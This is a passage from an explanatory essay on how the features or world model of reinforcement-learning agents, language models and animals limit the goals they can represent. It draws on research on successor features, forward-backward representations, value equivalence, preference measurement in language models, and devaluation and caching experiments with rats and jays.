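Suppose the heating agent has one feature that is 1 when the room is warm and another that is 1 when the sensor reads warm. As in the first example, the boiler warms the room nine times in ten and the reading matches the room, while the lamp produces a warm reading in a cold room. With γ = 0.9, something that happens at every step has a discounted total of 10. Always running the boiler therefore has successor features (9, 9), and always using the lamp has (0, 10). If the goal is a warm room, the weights are (1, 0), so the boiler policy is worth 9 and the lamp policy 0. If the goal is a warm reading, the weights are (0, 1), so the boiler policy is worth 9 and the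 lamp policy 10. The agent can switch goals by changing the two weights, without learning anything new about the boiler or the lamp.

The number of features limits the goals the agent can have. The fine heating model has four states, so a reward function that depends only on the state is a list of four numbers. With two features and a constant, the agent can adjust only three numbers. It can't represent the goal of having the reading match the room, for the same reason that an additive utility function can't.

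An agent of this kind can choose its weights by least squares, which minimises the squared difference between the weighted sum and the reward it should represent. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this recovers the exact reward when the reward lies in the features' *span*, meaning that some weighted sum of the features equals it. Rewards outside the span lead to errors and worse performance. For the matching goal, if the four states are equally common, least squares gives a reward of 0.5 in every state. The agent would then be indifferent to whether the sensor worked, even though its model distinguishes all four states. Adding a fourth feature that recorded a match would let the agent represent any reward function over the four states.

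Even features that distinguish infinitely many states may allow very few goals. If an agent's only feature is the temperature T, it can want the room to be as hot as possible or as cold as possible, or it can be indifferent. Adding T² as a second feature lets it aim for any target temperature t, because

−(T − t)² = −T² + 2tT − t²,

and the last term is a constant. But the agent still couldn't have two separate targets, such as 18 degrees and 24 degrees, because a quadratic function has at most one peak.

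Barreto and colleagues point out that the weighted sum can represent any reward in principle, since a designer can always include the desired reward as one of the features. But the designer must then know the goal in advance. Alternatively, the designer can use one feature for every possible transition, which covers every Markov reward. An environment with four states and two actions would need 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 features.

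An agent can represent a goal exactly and still pursue it badly. The agent in the 2016 paper stores several policies learned for earlier goals. When its goal changes, it evaluates all of them with the new weights, and in each state it takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as each stored policy, apart from a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if the value estimates are wrong by up to ε. There may still be a much better policy that the agent has not found. The method clearly outperformed the alternatives on a series of navigation tasks and on a simulated two-joint robot arm.

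### Learning features before there is a goal

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced an agent that learns its own features. The agent explores without any reward and learns two functions, F (forward) and B (backward), each returning d numbers. It represents a goal by a vector z, also of d numbers, and has a policy for each z.

Suppose the agent starts with action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. The agent learns F and B so that the product F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) approximates how much discounted time it will spend taking action a′ in state s′. (More exactly, the product is this amount of time divided by how common the pair is in the training data.)

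When somebody specifies a reward r, the agent proceeds in two steps:

1. It sets z to the average of r(s, a)B(s, a) over the training data.
2. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z)·z.

An action's value is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by the discounted time the agent spends earning it. If F and B are exact, F·B gives those times, so the value is F·z. The policy for z always takes the action with the highest F·z, and a policy that always takes the best action by its own values is optimal. An agent with exact F and B therefore has an optimal policy for every Markov reward and needs no planning to find it.

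An exact representation of this kind needs about as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is 40,000 for a 100-by-100 grid with four actions. If d is smaller, the agent must compress the reward, and Touati and Ollivier warn that it treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

The agent was tested in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm, and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. On the arm and in Ms. Pac-Man, the success rate rose consistently with d, and the best version matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. In a maze with four rooms, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. A map of its values was blurred around the goal, while the map for d = 75 was much sharper. The tests were small, with three training runs for each setting.

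A reward function over 148 positions is a list of 148 numbers. If B compresses it to d = 100 numbers, the agent can't distinguish at least 48 independent patterns of reward from no reward. Touati and Ollivier expect an agent to learn smooth rewards first and to lose local detail. This would explain why about 100 dimensions were enough for Ms. Pac-Man, since an agent can head for roughly the right place without that detail. An agent that had to visit every second position in a corridor and avoid the others would need it.

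The trained agents could also pursue goals that an ordinary goal-reaching agent can't be given after training. They reached a target while avoiding forbidden places, and went to the nearer of two targets. For the first goal, z is the target's B minus a multiple of each forbidden place's B.

In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave F the whole screen but let B depend only on the player's position. The agent had to avoid the monsters to reach its goals, but because B left them out, it couldn't have a goal about the monsters themselves, such as staying close to one. More detail in F would make the agent better at reaching positions without adding to the goals it could have.

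### Whether more dimensions help

More recent papers confirm that d limits an agent's goals, but they don't find that a larger d always leads to better results. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, so no finite d is enough when states are continuous. With fewer dimensions, the agent's estimates of optimal value can be wrong by any amount for some rewards. But multiplying a reward by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000 without changing what the agent should do. The size of the error therefore matters less than how often the agent chooses the wrong action, which the theorem doesn't determine.

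Zheng and colleagues also found that training may fail to find a good representation. In the original method, F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F, so each keeps changing while the agent learns the other. In a toy environment with three states and three actions, this method still had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps. They then tried a simpler version that learns only about the behaviour in its training data and improves on it once. This version reached its less ambitious target almost exactly within 40,000 steps.

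On standard benchmarks, both versions used the same number of dimensions, d. The simpler version raised the average score on four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot from 246 to 645, but scored slightly lower on a two-legged walker (379 compared with 400). So a better training method can more than double an agent's performance without adding dimensions.

In the simpler version, performance changed a lot as the number of dimensions, d, varied from 25 to 512, but larger values didn't consistently improve it. Fifty dimensions were sufficient for tasks with simulated bodies, and 128 did better than 512 on some maze and object-handling tasks.

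*BFM-Zero* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a humanoid robot. The network first learned to move without a specific task. It then had to copy recorded movements, reach given poses and maximise 24 rewards for actions such as walking sideways, crouching and raising its arms. The results below are from simulation and are averaged over two training runs.

| Dimensions of z | Error in copying movements | Error in reaching poses | Score on rewards |
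|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.40 | 1.69 | 214 |
| 128 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 264 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 273 |
| 512 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 307 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 252 |

Going from 32 to 256 dimensions improved the robot's performance on every task. Beyond 256, the robot got slightly better at copying movements and no better at reaching poses. Its score on rewards peaked at 512 dimensions and then fell sharply.

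The fall at 1,024 dimensions could mean that the network had learned worse behaviour, or that it had learned good behaviour but matched rewards to the wrong z. The researchers therefore searched for a better z by trial on some of the tasks, including ones on which the largest network had done badly, testing 1,024 candidates in each of 20 rounds. With the new z, the largest network matched or beat those with 32 and 256 dimensions. At least on these tasks, it could already behave as required, but the reward had not been translated into the right z.

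The translation also depended on the data, because the network infers z from examples of states and their rewards. It did better on common tasks, such as walking forwards, when the examples came from recordings of people moving, and better on less common ones, such as rotating or crouching, when they came from the robot's own experience. To convey a goal to such an agent, a designer therefore needs some examples in which the goal is achieved, even if the network can already represent that goal.

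Learning to predict can reduce the range of goals. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks that learn features by predicting their own next internal representation. With this objective alone, the features of different states tend to become more alike, which shrinks their span. Zhu's encoder that maps every history to the same constant is the extreme case. To prevent this, the paper adds a training term that keeps the features different from one another. It also tunes d, trying values from 64 to 1,024 and reporting the one with the best average in each environment.

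If an agent can't have a feature for everything, a designer has to decide which ones it should have. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that there is no reason to expect the features learned by the forward-backward method to be the best ones, and that a designer who knows which tasks are likely should train the features for those tasks. But the resulting skills can be too specialised. Training on a mixture of kinds of task should reduce this, though the paper doesn't establish by how much.

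Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, proved that the same features are best on average for three kinds of task: reaching a random state, collecting random rewards spread over all states, and collecting a few scattered rewards. The proof assumes that the agent stays close to some reference policy.

These features may also be tied to one environment. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in a coloured grid world and varied both the rewards and the environments. Agents that had learned without a goal adapted to new rewards when the environment stayed the same, but failed when it varied. Another method, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, did better as training became more varied, but it needed many reward functions. None of these agents should therefore count as able to pursue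 every goal in every environment.

### Models that serve one goal

An agent with only one goal can use a much simpler model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that an agent with limited resources should model only what it needs to calculate value. The definition uses the *Bellman update*, a basic step in many planning methods. Given a function v that assigns a value to each state, the update computes a new value for each state s under a policy:

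r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) v(s′),

where r(s) is the expected reward and P(s′ | s) is the probability that s′ comes next. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

Suppose a faulty boiler heats the room to either 15 or 25 degrees, with equal probability. An agent that wants the room to be as warm as possible values 15 degrees at 0, 20 degrees at 0.5 and 25 degrees at 1. A model in which the boiler always produces 20 degrees is wrong about every outcome, but it gives the boiler the correct expected value of 0.5. The agent therefore loses nothing by using this model for this goal.

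If the goal changes to a room at exactly 20 degrees, the boiler is worthless, but the simple model gives it the maximum value. The model still has a state for 20 degrees, so the agent can express its new goal but will pursue it incompetently. A value-equivalent model can also make some goals impossible to express by merging states that have the same value and the same prospects, as the coarse heating model does.

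A model can leave out less when it must give the right updates for more functions v. If v is 0 everywhere, the update is the reward. If v is 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, the update is the reward plus γ times the probability of reaching that state. A model that gives the right updates for all of these functions and for every action must therefore have every reward and transition probability right. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent competent at a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate model.

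Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of several earlier systems. The best known is MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games at a very high level without being told the rules. It plans with a learned model that is trained to predict only the quantities used in planning, such as rewards, values and good moves, and doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this approach with traditional ways of learning a model, which ignore the model's eventual use and may waste effort on irrelevant parts of the environment.

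MuZero is extremely capable even though its model wasn't trained to capture everything about its environment, which is evidence against any simple rule that more detail means more capability. But each version of MuZero was trained on a single game with a fixed objective, so its results don't show how well its model would serve another goal. The model might not even work if the goal changed from winning at chess to losing, because its training did little to teach it which positions arise when a player is trying to lose.

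### The cost of serving any goal

The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* generalises this trade-off. Many trained systems lack the separate world model, planner and reward function that intelligent systems are often pictured as having, so one can't simply replace the reward function and leave the rest alone. Planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computation, so it is more efficient to train a network that goes straight from situations to actions. The network's policy depends on the reward it was trained on, and may be very bad for a different one.

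The essay argues that an agent able to serve any goal has to learn and keep information that its current goal doesn't need, and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. This implies that real systems should fall somewhere between full flexibility and full specialisation, depending on their purpose and resources.

The forward-backward method allows a rough estimate of how much more compute an agent needs to represent every reward than to navigate. On a 100-by-100 grid, representing every reward exactly takes 40,000 dimensions. Touati and Ollivier argue that an agent that only has to navigate an n-dimensional grid needs just 2n, which is 4 here. The compute their algorithm uses grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so representing every reward would take 10,000 times as much.

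Serving many similar goals can be much easier. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained without a goal learned more quickly how to reach positions than one trained specifically to do so, and ended up about as good at it. Those goals all concerned the player's position, so learning to reach one position helped the agent reach others. How much harder it is to serve many goals seems to depend mainly on how much the goals have in common.

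Several readers replied that the essay doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The essay's author had already distinguished orthogonality in design, meaning that we can build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals. Only the second requires one agent to have the knowledge that every goal depends on. Under the first, one agent could want paperclips and know a great deal about metal, and another could want proofs and know a great deal about prime numbers, without either needing the other's knowledge.

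This reply protects the thesis, but the essay still has a point about detail and capability. If an agent has a fixed amount of memory and training, detail that serves only other goals leaves less of both for its current goal. Extra detail may then improve the agent's average performance over many goals but make it worse at its current one.

One reader suggested that large networks trained on human data have a limited version of runtime orthogonality, meaning that they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers most goals a person might have. If so, language models should be able to express a wide range of preferences, regardless of which ones they hold.

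### Preferences measured in language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) investigates whether language models have their own preferences or merely repeat opinions from their training data. The researchers asked models of varying capability to choose the outcome they preferred from each of many pairs. They then looked for a utility function that explained each model's choices, and tested whether it had the expected-utility property. They report that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and that capable models have similar preferences.

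One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose a model does rank A above B and B above C, but answers each of the three questions correctly only with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a cycle is then

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

| Probability of a correct answer | Share of triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25% |
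| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The share of cycles in a model's preferences could therefore fall from 21% to 1% just because the model reads the questions more accurately. Its preferences would look much more coherent without having changed. So a rise in coherence with capability doesn't, by itself, show that capable models have acquired new values.

A model forced to pick one of two outcomes also can't answer that it is indifferent or can't compare them. Its choice may depend on how the question is put. A model that always picks the first option will look indifferent between all outcomes if researchers ask every question in both orders and average the answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites several studies in which language models' choices changed with the order of the options,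 the method of questioning or the presentation of the task.

Abels and colleagues tested whether measured preferences predict what language models do. They gave models 15 established tests of preference from economics and related fields, and had them play three games in which private and common interests conflict. One was the public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

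Preferences estimated from the 15 tests didn't consistently predict choices in the games, but a model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. This suggests that language models have some stable tendencies that direct questions may not reveal. It also gives a reason not to assume that a model's stated preferences guide its behaviour. The study used different questions from *Utility Engineering*, so it isn't a replication and doesn't show that the earlier results were wrong.

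Preferences are hard to infer from choices in the games, because those choices also depend on what the player believes and how well it plans. A language model that contributes nothing to the pot may be selfish, may expect nobody else to contribute, or may be considering only the next round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with several sources of error, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last action and occasional random choices.

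Even a perfect measure of coherence would give only indirect evidence about the preferences a network can express. The coarse heating agent can be perfectly coherent with only one preference, for warm readings. A language model that always preferred the outcome with the shorter description would also never produce a cycle of preferences. Conversely, a network could represent many distinctions and still choose inconsistently because it had no settled attitude to them. A researcher could get more direct evidence by describing two outcomes that differ in a single detail and asking the network to choose on behalf of somebody who cares about that detail.

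Part of Abels and colleagues' study comes close to this. They instructed language models to adopt 24 profiles with different priorities, such as a strong concern for the environment. The models' choices in the games broadly matched these priorities, though how closely depended on the model, the game and the kind of preference. So the same network can make choices that fit quite different preferences, including ones it may not have without instructions.

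Capable models can have similar preferences even if a wide range of goals is possible for them. Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 strict rankings. If developers train their models on much the same text and reward much the same answers, the models could all end up with nearly the same ranking, even though each could still represent the other rankings. To find out whether capability or training causes the similarity, researchers would have to compare equally capable models that had learned from very different data.

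## Experiments on what animals can want

Researchers can't ask an animal which of two outcomes it prefers, as they can a language model, so they have to infer its preferences from its behaviour. A rat that presses a lever that delivers food may press because it wants the food. Or it may press out of habit, because food followed pressing in the past, without representing the food at all. To find out which, experimenters change how much the rat wants the food and see whether its pressing changes too.

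### Devaluing the outcome

Adams and Dickinson reported the classic experiment of this kind in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it worked:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenters gave the rats pellets to eat and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. A control group had the pellets and the illness at separate times.
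3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered any pellets.

In the last step, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control group.

The lever had to be disconnected for this result to be informative. If it had still delivered pellets, each unpleasant pellet could have taught the rat to stop pressing. With the lever disconnected, pressing had never produced anything the rat disliked. A habit is a link between a situation and a response, and the illness did not change that link because the rat fell ill away from the lever. To press less, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing produces pellets, and that it no longer wants them.

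Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, add that the rats also received a second food, which arrived whether or not they pressed. The rats pressed significantly less after the experimenters devalued the food that pressing produced than after they devalued the other food. So the rats represented which food the lever delivered. If their model had included only that pressing produces food, both foods would have been the same state in it, and an aversion to either should have had the same effect on pressing.

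Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice spent 45 minutes with one of two flavours of liquid food before the test. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour it had delivered than after filling up on the other.

### What long training changes

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses and rats that had earned it with 500. After the food was devalued, only the 100-press group pressed less. Adams suggested that rats at first represent the food's sensory properties, such as its taste, but after long training represent only how good it is. If he was right, long training makes the rat's model coarser, and the rat loses a preference because it has lost the distinction the preference depends on.

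Rats stay sensitive to a food's value for longer if they can choose between two actions that produce different foods, possibly because experience of two foods keeps the details relevant. Klossek and colleagues tested this with 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to start clips from two cartoon series. Half could choose between two butterflies on every trial, and the other half saw only one at a time. Both groups saw about ten clips from each series.

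The researchers then showed the children three clips from one series five times to make them tire of it. In a one-minute test in which neither butterfly started a clip, the children who had been given a choice favoured the butterfly for the other cartoon, but the rest showed no such preference. Experiencing two outcomes was therefore not enough to produce this preference. The experiment doesn't show whether choosing helps children remember the details of an outcome or use them.

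Research on rats suggests that long training doesn't erase the details of what they have learned. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action depend on the food's value again. The amount of training doesn't by itself determine whether a habit forms. One method produced a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, while another produced none after about 1,054. In the second method, rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, and half of the tones brought no food. When every tone brought food, rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions when the reward is predictable.

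A rat that presses a lever out of habit may therefore still have the distinction in its model, although the distinction no longer guides its pressing. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing for a food that the experimenters had paired with illness, but they visited the food tray less often than rats with no aversion to it. Recording only lever presses would have missed the rats' dislike of the food.

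A rat that has become ill after drinking a sugar solution sometimes has to taste the solution again before its aversion affects what it does. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. After the solution was paired with illness once, the rats performed the second action less but the first action as often as before. In another experiment, rats that tasted the solution again before the test also performed the first action less. An animal can thus have a model that links an action to an outcome, and an aversion to that outcome, but fail to combine them when it acts.

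### Needs the animal does not yet feel

The rats in these experiments acted on how they currently felt about a food. According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, no non-human animal can act for a future need that it doesn't feel now. For example, expecting to be hungry tomorrow couldn't lead a full animal to store food.

If the hypothesis is true because animals can't represent their own future needs, they can't have preferences that depend on those needs. "Food here tomorrow, when I am hungry" and "food here tomorrow, when I am full" would be the same state in the animal's model, so it couldn't value one above the other. This claim resembles Taylor's remark that animals unable to do mathematics won't value its beauty, but it is easier to test. However, the hypothesis could also be true because animals can represent tomorrow's hunger but aren't moved by it.

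Scrub-jays are good subjects for such tests because they hide, or *cache*, food and recover it later. A jay that has eaten a lot of one food loses interest in it but still wants other foods. In 2007 Correia, Dickinson and Clayton used this by feeding jays one food before caching and a different one before recovery. A jay that was full of food A while caching would want food B then, but would want A when it came back.

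According to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021), the jays reportedly preferred to cache the food they would lack later, even though they had little desire for it at the time. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that the jays did not prefer to cache the food that would become more desirable.

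Both descriptions could fit the same data. Suppose jays that will want A later store five pieces of A and five of B, while jays that won't want it store two of A and eight of B. The first group stores a larger share of A than the second, which suggests that the future matters to the jays, but the first group still doesn't store more A than B.

Raby and colleagues published a different test in the same year, using eight scrub-jays and two side rooms. Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds* explains that the jays spent some mornings shut in one room for two hours without breakfast, and other mornings in the other room with ground-up food, which they couldn't cache. They could eat freely for the rest of the day. After six days, the researchers gave the jays whole pine nuts one evening and let them cache in both rooms for the first time.

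The jays cached an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on animals' and people's sense of time, so about 75% of the food went where the jays would need it. If jays had no preference between the rooms, a difference this large would occur by chance in about 2% of such experiments. In a second experiment, the jays got a different food for breakfast in each room, and they preferred to store in each room the food they had not been given there.

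### Two simpler explanations

Amodio and colleagues discuss two ways to explain these results without foresight. One is that a jay learns when it recovers its food. If it finds something it wants, it may remember having stored that food in that place and store it there again. This could explain Correia's result, because the jays cached and recovered food several times. It can't explain Raby's, because those jays had only one chance to cache and so had never found out which choice was better.

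The other explanation, suggested by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, is that jays tend to store a food wherever they have found less of it. This would spread out their supplies and protect them from thieves that raid only one kind of food. The tendency explains both of Raby's experiments. A jay that follows this rule needs to remember where it has found each food, but it doesn't need to represent tomorrow or hunger. Together, the two explanations cover all the findings, which neither does alone.

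Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, reported that Eurasian jays, too, could provide for two different future desires while feeling a conflicting one, and argued that this answered the criticisms of earlier work. Amodio and colleagues reply that these jays could also have learned from what they found when they recovered their caches.

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which foresight and Shettleworth's rule lead to opposite choices. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation for nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. About three hours after the last visit, the jays could cache both foods in all three rooms. The table shows one of the sequences.

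| Room | Food on the three visits | Food due on the next visit | A jay that plans stores more | A jay that evens out supplies stores more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |
| B | macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts |
| C | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |

The six jays that completed the test followed neither the pattern expected from planning nor the one expected from evening out supplies. Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models, and the one in which each bird had its own favourite food but ignored the room had a probability of 0.997. The best planning model had a probability of 0.0014, and the best model of evening out supplies had 0.00001. The small amount of support for planning came from a single bird. Another bird cached nothing, and a third cached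 only one item.

A simpler version, in which the rooms contained either one food or none, gave a less decisive result. The model in which jays ignored the room had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for evening out supplies and 0.002 for planning.

These experiments don't show that Raby's jays lacked foresight. They tested a different species, on a schedule that kept changing. Such a schedule may have been hard to follow, and a wild jay would rarely encounter one. Amodio and colleagues say that, with one test per bird, they can exclude only very large effects.

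### Other species

*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review, reports mixed results in other studies. Canada jays failed a version of the breakfast test, although they are also corvids (the crow family). In tests of whether animals would act for a need they didn't currently feel, squirrel monkeys succeeded, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. The review adds that some of the positive findings have failed to replicate.

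Researchers have mostly given apes a different kind of test, which the psychologist Endel Tulving based on an Estonian story. In the story, a girl dreams of a pudding that she can't eat because she has no spoon, so the next night she goes to bed with a spoon under her pillow. An animal passes the *spoon test* if it collects a tool in one place for later use in another. *Why might animals remember?* describes a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans chose tools that would later get them a reward in another room, sometimes over an immediate reward.

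Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, considers the results from jays, apes and ravens inconsistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. But a weakness of the spoon test is that the animal may already want the reward. *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* describes ruling this out as the hardest part of testing foresight. An ape that picks up a tool because it wants a grape now is planning ahead, but for a need it already feels. Raby's and Correia's experiments test the hypothesis more directly because they were designed to separate present wants from future ones.

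### A missing concept or a missing motive

An animal can pass a well-designed test only if it represents the relevant distinction, cares about it and can act on it, so an animal that fails could lack any one of these. In Amodio's simpler test, even a jay that knew which room would be empty had little reason to stock it, because the jay would spend only 15 minutes there without food before returning to an aviary where it could eat. Raby's jays, by contrast, had to wait two hours for breakfast.

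Experiments that offer animals a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later can also be a poor measure of foresight. *Why might animals remember?* points out that future rewards are so unreliable in many natural environments that waiting for them may not be worthwhile. An animal that takes the small reward may therefore understand the choice and still prefer not to wait.

Experimenters can distinguish a missing concept from a missing motive by giving the animal another reason to use the same distinction. Suppose a jay could immediately earn its favourite food by pecking a red light if tomorrow's room will be empty and a green one if it won't. If the jay also pecked correctly when the experimenters changed the order of the rooms, its model would have to distinguish the two kinds of morning. If it then failed to store food in the empty room, there would have to be another explanation,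 such as a lack of interest. The test would not show that the jay could represent how hungry it was going to be, and a jay might fail only because it found the lights confusing.

Comparisons between species can't yet show whether a more detailed model brings a wider range of goals. Researchers have tested only a few species, often with fewer than ten animals of each, and the species differ in diet, housing and training as well as in what they can represent. Researchers would also need to measure the detail of each species' model separately from its preferences. If they used success in the breakfast test as evidence of both a more detailed model and an additional preference, the two would go together by definition.
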